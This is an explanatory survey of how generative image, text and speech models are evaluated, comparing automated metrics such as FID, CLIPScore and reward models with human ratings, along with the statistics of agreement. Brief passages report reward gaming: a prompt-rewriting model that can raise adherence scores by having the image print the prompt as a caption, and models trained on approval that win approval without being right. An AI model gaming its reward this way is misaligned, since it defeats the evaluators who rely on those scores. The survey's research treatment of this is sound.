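# Automated metrics versus human judgment in evaluating generative models

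## What do automated metrics and human raters each measure?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, video, sound or text, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. It learns from a large collection of examples. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released in 2022, learned from captioned pictures. To compare the quality of two models, developers can ask people to judge the outputs or use an automated metric to compute a score as a substitute for human judgment.

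Most requests people make of generative models have no single correct answer. Software can check a sum or run code against tests, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts such tasks with image generation, where quality has several dimensions and there is no ground truth. Many good pictures could satisfy the prompt "a photo of three dogs" while sharing almost no pixels. Text requests often have many good answers too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort real requests to GPT-4, and it labelled 26,070 as open to many good answers and only 8,817 as closed. When 25 people compared pairs of answers to open requests, they often disagreed. Writing a few reference answers in advance is only a partial solution. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text,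 Visual and Speech Generations* that a handful of references cannot cover the range of acceptable outputs, so comparing an answer with them may penalise it for being different even if it is good.

Many automated metrics therefore compare embeddings instead of raw outputs. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an image, clip or text, so that similar items lie close together. Two photographs of a spaniel on a beach may differ in every pixel and still have nearby embeddings. Image evaluation very often uses the networks Inception and CLIP. Inception was trained to name the objects in photographs. CLIP was trained on captioned images to place a picture near its own caption, so it can be used to measure how close a picture is to a sentence. An embedding captures only what its network learned to detect. CLIP is poor at counting, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023)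 point out in *TIFA*, so a picture of four dogs may lie about as close to the words "three dogs" as a correct picture does.

Similarity scores also need a baseline to be interpretable. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that language models repeat themselves heavily. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that the answers are similar partly because they respond to the same request, so randomly paired answers are a weak baseline. Some of the effect remained in their reanalysis, and they left open whether the wider claim holds.

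### Four things "better" can mean

Fidelity is how realistic or well made individual outputs are. Diversity is how much of the variety in a reference set of real examples the outputs cover. A model can gain on one and lose on the other. StyleGAN, a face generator, has a setting called truncation that keeps its random inputs near their average, which makes the faces more typical. In *HYPE* (2019), Zhou, Gordon and colleagues asked people to tell StyleGAN's faces from real photographs. People erred 27.6% of the time with truncation and 19.0% without it, so truncation made the faces more convincing. But truncation worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the whole batch of outputs with the reference set. FID was 13.8 with truncation and 4.4 without it, where lower is better, probably because truncation removes unusual faces along with badly made ones.

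Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, found the same trade-off across successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer versions made images that were more realistic and followed their prompts better, but were less varied. The results depended heavily on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Raising it improved realism and prompt-following but reduced variety. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, still describe image models as tuned for the quality of single images, with less variety across several images as a result.

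Prompt adherence, which much of the literature calls "alignment" or "consistency", is whether an output shows or says what the prompt asked for. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt for a man jumping into a river that produced a man standing. Such a picture can still be flawless as a photograph. Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator and warn that this can raise an automated adherence score while spoiling the picture, for instance by having the generator print the prompt as a caption inside the image. Increasing variety can also reduce adherence. One method they tested, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding during generation, multiplied the measured diversity of the Qwen-Image model by 2.4 and cut its adherence score by 9%.

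Preference is which output people choose when asked which they like better. It depends on fidelity and adherence, but also on taste. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, where fidelity should be roughly equal, participants tended to favour the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about fidelity and quality.

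The same study shows that raising a preference score can make images follow the prompt less closely. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the image model PixArt-α initially produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a zero-to-one scale. The researchers then adjusted the model's starting noise to raise the score from HPSv2.1, a network trained to predict human preferences. The preference score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but predicted attractiveness rose to 0.87, so the images no longer matched the prompt.

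### The families of automated evaluators

Automated evaluators differ in what they take as input. A Fréchet distance takes two sets of embeddings, one from generated outputs and one from a reference set, and returns a single number for how far apart they are. It is called FID for images, FVD for video and FAD for audio. The calculation doesn't use prompts, so a model that drew cats when asked for dogs, and dogs when asked for cats, could score well as long as the overall mix was right. It also can't grade a single image. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, object that FID conflates diversity with fidelity, which leaves a developer with a bad score unsure what to fix.

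Astolfi and colleagues avoided that by measuring precision and recall separately. Precision is the chance that a generated image falls within the range of the real ones, and recall is the chance that a real image falls within the range of the generated ones. The Vendi Score, which also evaluates whole sets, needs no reference set. It estimates the effective number of distinct items among those generated.

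Per-item similarity scores evaluate one output at a time. CLIPScore measures how closely the CLIP embeddings of an image and a text match. Retrieval precision compares an image with its prompt and a set of decoy prompts, and records how often the true prompt ranks first. Both are meant to measure prompt adherence. In text evaluation, BERTScore compares a generated answer with a reference answer by matching the embeddings of their words.

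Question-answering checks also take an image and its prompt, but they break the prompt into parts. In TIFA, built by Hu and colleagues, a language model extracts the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs" from "A photo of three dogs" and writes two questions for each, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second model answers the questions from the text alone, and the pipeline drops any on which the two models disagree. A vision model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. A developer can see which questions failed, but can't see this from a similarity score. VQAScore, which *TerraVis* (2026) describes as the simpler approach, puts the whole prompt into one fixed question and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

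Learned reward models take a prompt and an output and return a score that predicts which output people would prefer. The main ones for images are ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series. They are closely related to the similarity scores, since researchers made several of them by training CLIP further on human ratings, as *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) explains. Reward models learn to favour whatever swayed the raters. *Guidance Matters* (2026) argues that people like colourful pictures, so metrics trained on their choices favour bright ones and give undeserved credit to a high guidance scale, which saturates colours.

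A prompted judge is a general-purpose language or vision-language model that evaluates outputs according to written instructions. It receives these instructions, the prompt, one or two outputs and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a grade or a choice, often with reasons. In principle, it can assess any of the four targets, depending on the instructions, though it would need a set of outputs to assess diversity. The distinction between prompted judges and reward models has blurred because researchers now also fine-tune multimodal language models on human preferences to return scores directly.

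### How people judge

In the simplest human test, raters judge whether images are real or fake. In HYPE, which Zhou and colleagues designed, each rater labels 50 real and 50 generated images. An error rate of 50% means that the rater is guessing. A timed version shows each image for between 0.1 and 1 second, shortening the exposure as the rater succeeds, to find the shortest exposure at which people can still tell real from fake. The test measures fidelity. It involves no prompt, so it doesn't measure how well an image matches one, and it detects a lack of diversity only if raters notice that the fakes resemble one another. Zhou and colleagues suggested using an automated measure for diversity.

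On a rating scale, raters give each output a grade, commonly from 1 to 5, and the average over raters is called a mean opinion score. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate scales for fidelity and prompt adherence, with a specific description for every grade. It chooses grades over comparisons because an image can win a comparison just because the other image is poor, and because grades allow comparison with models released years later. Grades are noisier, however, since people find it harder to give an absolute grade than to choose between outputs. Raters can also grade how much they like an output overall, but they cannot judge diversity while seeing one output at a time.

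In a pairwise preference test, the rater picks the better of two outputs or ranks several. What the answer means depends on the instruction, which varies across the large public datasets. Pick-a-Pic's instruction is "Click the image you personally prefer." The dataset behind the HPS series combines personal taste, adherence and image quality in one instruction, while ImageReward's instructions cover adherence, fidelity and harmlessness. Mannering and colleagues found that attractive faces influenced choices more when they asked for aesthetic preference than when they asked for fidelity. Of the five preference models they examined, ImageReward had the scores most weakly linked to attractiveness, which is consistent with its instructions, although the models also differ in other ways.

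Measuring diversity requires a separate comparison, between sets of outputs. Albuquerque and colleagues showed raters two sets of images side by side and asked which was more diverse. With four images in each set, raters matched the known answer 30% of the time when the question named no attribute and 82.5% of the time when it named one, such as color for apples. With eight images in each set, accuracy was 53.3% even when the question named the attribute, but rose to 77.9% when raters were first asked to count the distinct kinds in each set. "Which is more diverse?" is evidently too vague a question for people to answer consistently.

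Error marking yields the most detail. Liang and colleagues had three people mark each of about 18,000 images, placing points on regions that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt and clicking the words in the prompt that didn't match the image. The same people also rated plausibility, adherence, aesthetics and overall quality on separate five-point scales. The marks show where an image fails in fidelity or adherence, while the ratings of aesthetics and overall quality come closer to measuring preference.

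Public voting arenas collect preferences at scale. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a visitor types a prompt, sees the outputs of two anonymous models and votes for the left, the right, a tie or "both are bad". The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. An arena ranks whole models by preference on prompts that users care about, but the votes don't record why people preferred an output. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a ranking from their own participants' choices. More attractive generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 points. When the real photographs were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller in that comparison.

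### Why developers use metrics anyway

Of 37 text-to-image papers that Otani and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 17 reported no human evaluation. A single human study can be affordable. Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours at five cents each, or about $750, and Zhou and colleagues could score a model with 30 raters for $60. Automated metrics are easier to repeat, however. Anyone who runs the same code on the same files should get the same number, whereas a new group of raters will give somewhat different answers. Only four of the 20 papers that used human raters disclosed how many rated each sample.

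The cost becomes prohibitive during development, when a team wants to evaluate every small change. Zhou and colleagues did apply HYPE at three points in StyleGAN's training, and found that the error rate rose from 29.5% to 50.3%. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that HYPE cannot be used to monitor training, although applying it at thousands of checkpoints would not be feasible.

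Developers now also use metrics to train models. In preference tuning, they generate several outputs for each prompt, compare them and train the model to favour the preferred ones. People can make the comparisons, but *SPROUT* (2026) notes that reward models and automated checks make the procedure cheap enough to repeat. Training can require far more ratings than people could practically supply. Khanuja and colleagues scored 256 images at each of 800 training steps, more than 200,000 in all. At the 18 seconds and five cents per rating in Otani's study, a single human rating for each image would have taken about 1,000 hours and cost some $10,000, and training would have had to wait for the ratings.

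A metric that agrees with people may stop agreeing once developers tune models to score well on it, because tuning can produce outputs unlike those on which researchers checked the agreement. Some researchers now plan for this. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) used ImageReward and one version of an aesthetic score to build its training data. To check for what it calls "evaluation circularity", it also reports HPSv2, PickScore and a second version of the aesthetic score, none of which it used to build the data.

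## How is agreement between a metric and people measured, and how reliable are the people?

To check a metric, researchers collect human ratings and metric scores for the same outputs and calculate how well they match. Much of the method comes from machine translation. Since 2007, the field's annual competition, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has tested how closely automated metrics follow human ratings of the competing systems. The measured agreement depends on the statistic used, which models take part and how consistently people rate them.

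### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation (ρ, or rho) applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores. Kendall's correlation (τ, or tau) compares pairs of models. If C is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D)/(C + D) when there are no ties. Pairwise accuracy is C/(C + D), the share of pairs that the metric orders the same way people do, and guessing would give about 50%.

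Suppose people and a metric both score five invented models:

| Model | Mean human rating (1–5) | Human rank | Metric score | Metric rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1 | 72 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3.9 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.8 | 3 | 70 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3.7 | 4 | 73 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 3.6 | 5 | 71 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. With n models and no ties, Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6 × (that sum)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. The metric puts four of the ten pairs in the wrong order (A–B, A–D, C–D and C–E), so its pairwise accuracy is 60%. Pearson's r is also 0.30.

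Adding a sixth model, F, that produces mostly garbage raises all three measures of agreement, even though the metric is no better than before at ordering the five models that anyone would consider using. People give F 1.8 and the metric gives it 40, so it comes last on both lists. The squared differences still add up to 14, but with six models ρ becomes 1 − 84/210 = 0.60. Pairwise accuracy rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%, and Pearson's r rises to 0.99.

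In real data, a few outlying systems can inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 WMT results and found that the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 over 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 once two outliers were removed. An outlier can also hide agreement. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 with an outlier included and 0.82 without it, because the metric had scored a bad system too highly. Leaving out that system would conceal a real error, so it's best to report both figures.

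Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive to outliers and closer to developers' usual question of whether one version is better than another. However, it treats a near-tie and a wide gap alike. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers the strength of evidence for each ranking. For each pair of systems, it calculates one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric scores, and gives more credit the closer they are. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, ordinary pairwise accuracy records an error, while the soft version gives 0.90 of a point. According to *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), a 2026 competition for speech-translation metrics used soft pairwise accuracy to compare whole systems and Kendall's τ for single translations.

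### Ties

Raters often give two outputs the same score, though two models rarely have exactly the same average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that expert translators scored both translations equally in 53% of English–German pairs in the 2022 WMT data, mostly because neither contained an error. Such ties should become more common as systems improve.

Versions of Kendall's τ treat ties differently, and some score a worse metric above a better one. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which misorders only the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with different scores for the four translations that people scored equally. A version of τ that skips tied pairs gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a correctly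 predicted tie as correct, so the first metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right (93%) and the second gets 9 (60%).

Counting ties puts metrics that return long decimals at a disadvantage, because their scores are rarely equal. Metric-X, one of the best translation metrics of 2022, tied on only 0.7% of English–German pairs, while a metric that prompted GPT-4 for a score tied on 69.6%. To make the comparison fair, Deutsch and colleagues treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties and set the cut-off where agreement with people is highest.

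### Whole models and single outputs

Agreement between a metric and people can be measured by comparing their average scores for whole models (system level) or their scores for single outputs (item level). Metrics usually agree with people more closely at the system level, a pattern that *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) traces through earlier studies of generated text.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose each of model A's images deserves one point more than model B's image for the same prompt, and the metric's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of five points. The metric will score A's image higher in only about 56% of single comparisons. If its scores are averaged over 100 images from each model, most of the random error cancels, and model A will have the higher average about 92% of the time.

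Systematic errors don't cancel out. If the metric also adds two points to every image from model B, perhaps because B uses brighter colours, B will wrongly get the higher average about 92% of the time, and using more images would make that mistake more likely.

Averaging by system can raise a metric's agreement with people, but the agreement may still be weak. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) report that UTMOSv2, a network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech, had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with human ratings on a collection of synthetic speech with audible flaws. Averaging by system raised it to 0.84. On collections of clean speech, no metric's correlation exceeded 0.50 even after averaging.

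*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metric scores as biased but consistent. When there are few human ratings, or two systems are nearly equal in quality, a metric can therefore be more likely than the human sample to pick the better system. In a WMT case that Wei and Jia cite, the first human evaluation disagreed with most of the metrics about two systems, but a second evaluation agreed with the metrics.

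A metric used to rank models on a leaderboard needs system-level agreement with people. A developer who uses a metric to choose the best of several outputs, or to train a model on its own outputs, needs item-level agreement, which a high correlation over model averages doesn't establish.

### What six models can show

A correlation over a handful of models is weak evidence even without an obvious outlier. HYPE, the 2019 real-or-fake test by Zhou and colleagues, is an example. Each run used 30 raters who had correctly classified at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the generated ones in a qualifying test. The models were GANs, an older type of image generator. Four were trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The other two results came from StyleGAN trained on a second collection, FFHQ, with and without truncation. The raters separated the models clearly, with error rates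 on CelebA ranging from 3.8% for WGAN-GP to 50.7% for StyleGAN.

Over these six results, the Spearman correlation between HYPE and FID was −0.029 (p = 0.96). The ideal is −1, since good models have a high HYPE score and a low FID. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a related way of comparing two sets of embeddings, did better at −0.609 (p = 0.20). If KID had no relationship with human judgment, about one in five studies of this size would still find a correlation at least that far from zero. With only six models, the correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful metric.

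The FID result is just as fragile. StyleGAN's CelebA faces fooled people most often but had by far the worst FID, 131.7. Without that data point, the published scores give a correlation of −0.80 for the remaining five. Such a large change shows that six points can establish little, though it isn't a reason to discard the StyleGAN score. The calculation also pools FIDs measured against two reference sets, which don't share a common scale. Zhou and colleagues concluded that FID "is not highly correlated with human judgment", but the much larger image-realism study by Stein and colleagues is a better test of that claim.

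Agreement also varies widely in translation data. For German–English in 2019, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth but put the top four in reverse order.

### The noise ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how well any metric can appear to perform. Suppose that for every pair of images in a test, 80% of people would prefer the same image. A metric that always chose the more popular image would match a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time, and no metric could do better. Once a metric reaches this limit, called the noise ceiling, the data can't show any further improvement.

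A metric's ceiling depends on what it is compared with. In the same example, two randomly chosen raters would agree on only 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while an ideal metric that always picked the option most people prefer would agree with a single rater on 80%. Against the majority vote of five raters, it would score 94%, because a majority is less noisy than one person. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes this point about essay grades, where researchers have often treated agreement between two human markers as the ceiling. That figure generally understates the agreement a program could reach with the markers' average, so a metric that exceeds human agreement may still have room to improve.

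Taking the majority or average of several human judgments still leaves some noise. Wei and Jia estimated that a metric that always identified the better translation system would appear wrong on 4.7% of pairs of systems, because the human verdicts were sometimes wrong.

Estimates of the ceiling can also be too high. Asonitis and colleagues measured how often individual listeners sided with the majority, using only pairs with a clear majority. Listeners did so 88.7% of the time for older synthetic speech with audible flaws and 76.4% of the time for clean speech from four commercial systems. But each listener's own vote counts toward the majority. If 15 listeners all guessed, about 60% would still be in the majority on an average pair, and more on pairs selected for a clear majority. A stricter test is to split the 15 listeners for each pair into two random groups and compare the groups' majorities.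 The two majorities agreed only 53% of the time for the commercial systems, against 81% for the older speech. A metric that scores near 50% on the commercial clips may be failing mainly because listeners share hardly any preference for it to predict.

Recent datasets of images and text mostly report agreement of between 70% and 85%, although they measure it in different ways. For images:

- Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, report average agreement of 76.5% in their preference dataset, HPDv3, compared with 59.9% in its predecessor, HPDv2.
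- In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs. When two of them both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time on average.
- Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had professional designers compare graphic designs from four recent image models, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2. They put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%.

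For text, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people comparing answers.

Percentages like these can overstate how reliable raters are, since raters who guess will agree on about half of all two-way choices. Researchers often report a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With ties counted as a third answer, the three raters who agreed on 83.8% of decided pairs had a kappa of only 0.49. Agreement can be higher when the question is narrower. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) asked raters to judge only whether an image matched its description, and found an average kappa of 0.68, with values for individual pairs of raters ranging from 0.41 to 0.87.

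Keeping only clear-cut pairs can also raise agreement. Ma and colleagues trained their reward model only on annotated pairs where confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95%. This removes noise from the training data, but also many pairs that are hard to judge. A model's accuracy on clear-cut pairs is weak evidence of how well it will choose between two good images.

### Where human judgment goes wrong

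Some disagreement comes from careless or unqualified raters. Otani and colleagues varied the entry requirements for the same image-rating task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers who only had to be adults with a good record on the site spent a median of 12 seconds on each item and gave Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5 for fidelity. Workers with the site's "Master" status spent 25 seconds and gave them 2.65. Agreement, measured by a chance-corrected statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.11 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. Otani and colleagues also raised agreement on fidelity from 0.18 to 0.39 by asking whether the image looked AI-generated, instead of asking about image quality in general, and by labelling the answers more precisely.

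Careful raters can still respond to the wrong things. Hosking and colleagues, cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. An apparent preference for formatting is harder to interpret. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from compar:IA, a public arena for language models run by the French government. In one set of comparisons, the winning answer had more bold text, lists and headers than the loser in 51.6% of cases, and the losing answer had more in 40.9%. Models that used more formatting also tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.60). Voters may be biased towards attractive presentation, or better models may organise their answers better. The votes don't show which explanation is right, so a leaderboard that statistically adjusts for style may remove some real quality along with the bias.

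Papers often leave out the details needed to judge the quality of a human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed human evaluations of long generated texts in language-processing papers and found that 23% didn't give the number of raters, 15% didn't give the number of samples and only 46% reported how well the raters agreed. The median number of raters, where reported, was three. None of the text-to-image papers in Otani and colleagues' 2023 survey reported agreement. Many used fewer than 100 samples per model, although Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 to get a stable ranking of the models they tested.

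Even a well-run study measures the opinions of a particular group of people. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk with pairs of language models drawn from a set of 28. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over.

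Age doesn't always matter this much. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared language models on marketing ideas, found that rankings did not differ significantly by age or gender, though Americans favoured a different model from Australians and Britons. The models in that study were close in quality overall, and its task was much narrower than open conversation. The only way to find out whether a ranking from one population holds for another is to test both.

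People's standards may also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, with a median gap of 23 days. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written control idea. The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues had tuned their system to the first set of ratings and used it to select the second set of AI ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but subtracting each person's change on the control idea turned this gain into a loss of 0.16 points.

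The evidence for a general upward drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The corrected result for the AI ideas is also uncertain. Its interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, which is compatible with a modest improvement. The study shows more clearly that individuals were inconsistent. Test–retest reliability, for which 1 would mean identical ratings both times, was 0.59 for the control idea. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of opinion. They recommend repeating some items in every round, which at least lets researchers estimate how much of an apparent improvement comes from the raters.

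### When people are the right reference

Human judgments are still needed when the aim is to find out what people see or prefer. A developer who wants to know whether viewers mistake generated faces for photographs has to measure how often viewers do so. Software that detected invisible traces of generation might identify fakes more accurately, but it would be a worse measure of how real they look. Likewise, if people prefer saturated colours, a study of their preferences should record that, whether or not a photographer would approve. Even Wei and Jia, who found cases where a metric beats a small human sample, define a system's true quality as the average rating it would get from unlimited human judgments. The remedy for noisy ratings in these cases is to collect more of them, from suitable people, with clearer questions.

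Other questions, such as whether medical advice is safe, have answers that don't depend on what raters like. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared people's choices between clinical answers with separate grades for accuracy, harmlessness and other aspects of safety. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical grades. Clinicians' checks are a better reference for medical safety, particularly because a model trained on approval can learn to win approval without being right. Ordinary users may also have little basis for judging safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which of two models was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked for an overall winner.

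In translation, WMT used to rely on crowd workers' overall scores, but since 2020 it has used expert translators who mark specific errors, and Deutsch and colleagues consider the experts' scores more reliable. Expertise matters less for questions of taste. The professional designers in Zhu and colleagues' study showed roughly twice as much shared preference on typography and spatial accuracy as on colour harmony.

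## How does the Fréchet Inception Distance turn images into a score?

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as an improvement on the Inception Score. The Inception Score uses the Inception network to classify what each generated image shows. It is high when the network is confident about each image and the images together cover many kinds of object. Because the calculation uses no real images, a model could get the maximum score by repeating one clear picture for each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train Inception. FID compares the generated images with real ones.

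### The computation

Heusel and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Generate 50,000 images with the model.
2. Run each image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer produces, just before the network names an object. These numbers are the image's embedding.
3. Do the same for the reference set. Heusel and colleagues used all the images in the training data.
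4. For each set, calculate the mean embedding (2,048 averages) and the covariance matrix, a 2,048-by-2,048 table that records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together.
5. Put the two means and two covariance matrices into a formula for the distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

If m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the reference set, and m₂ and C₂ are those of the generated set, the formula is:

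FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2√(C₁C₂))

The mean term, ‖m₁ − m₂‖², is the squared straight-line distance between the two average embeddings. It grows if the generated images differ consistently from the real ones. In the covariance term, √ is a matrix square root and Tr (the trace) adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. This term is zero when the two covariance matrices are identical, and grows if the generated images vary too little or too much, or if their features occur in the wrong combinations. A lower FID is better, and it is zero only when the means and covariances both match.

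If each image is described by one number instead of 2,048, the covariance term reduces to the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the real images' values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images' values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean term is 0.5² = 0.25, the covariance term is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the total is 0.29. If both sets follow bell curves, 0.29 is the smallest average squared distance that the generated values would have to move to match the real ones.

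With two numbers per image, the score also depends on how the numbers vary together. Suppose both numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each set, but their correlation is 0.9 in the real images and 0 in the generated ones. Either number alone would give a score of 0, but the formula gives 0.61 for the pair. A model could make this kind of error if it drew beaks and fur as often as they appear in the real images but put beaks on furry animals.

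### What the mean and covariance leave out

Two very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. In the one-number example, suppose half the generated values cluster around −0.9 and half around +0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 1, as in the real data, so the distance is 0. But values near 0, which are the most common in the real data, are only about a quarter as common in the generated data. A model could similarly produce images at two extremes and few of the ordinary ones in between without raising its FID.

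Heusel and colleagues compared only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons", though they knew a full comparison would need more statistics. They assumed a Gaussian distribution because it adds the least structure beyond those two. Inception embeddings are not really Gaussian. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that their values are never negative and that about 2% are typically exactly zero.

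Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* that non-Gaussian embeddings don't by themselves discredit FID, because the formula also holds within a wider family of "elliptical" distributions. That is correct, but elliptical distributions are symmetric about their mean, and a pile-up of values at zero breaks that symmetry. A safer defence is that the formula never gives more than the true distance between two distributions with the given means and covariances. So, apart from sampling error, a high FID reflects a real difference between the two sets of embeddings, though they can also differ when FID is low.

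### The network and the reference set

FID also depends on what Inception learned from sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that matching the reference set's mix of ImageNet classes lowers FID without changing how good the images look (discussed in Dufour, Efros and Pérez, *The FID Lottery*, 2026). Other networks can replace Inception in the same formula, as video and audio networks do in FVD and FAD.

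A more specialised network isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues used 24 versions of three generators to produce retinal images that would supplement scarce training data for medical software. FID's ranking of the generators did not match how much their images helped the software. Six other metrics, including one that used a network trained on retinal images, mostly agreed with FID and had the same problem, so Inception can't be the only cause. How closely images resemble a reference set is different from how useful they are as training data.

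Even the way images are resized can change the score. Inception takes images of a fixed size, and common software libraries shrink them in different ways, some of which leave jagged artefacts. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that such choices could produce "vastly different" scores and released a standard program, cleanfid, to prevent these differences. According to Dufour and colleagues, the differences can be as large as the gains that papers present as a new state of the art.

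The reference set determines what counts as a good image. When Heusel and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs into a set of celebrity faces, FID rose with the share of ImageNet photographs, although every image was a real photograph. A model that makes excellent illustrations will likewise score badly against a reference set of snapshots. If the reference set is the training data, a program that returned every training image once would get a perfect score of 0 without creating anything. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) warns that models which memorise images or overproduce common types can have a low FID despite covering the variety of real images poorly.

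### Why the number of images matters

FID is too high on average when it is calculated from a limited number of images. Even a perfect generator's sample will have a slightly different mean and covariance from the full distribution. The true distance is then zero, and since FID can't be negative, these chance differences can only raise it. *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Both sets come from the same source, so the true distance should be about zero, but FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 images.

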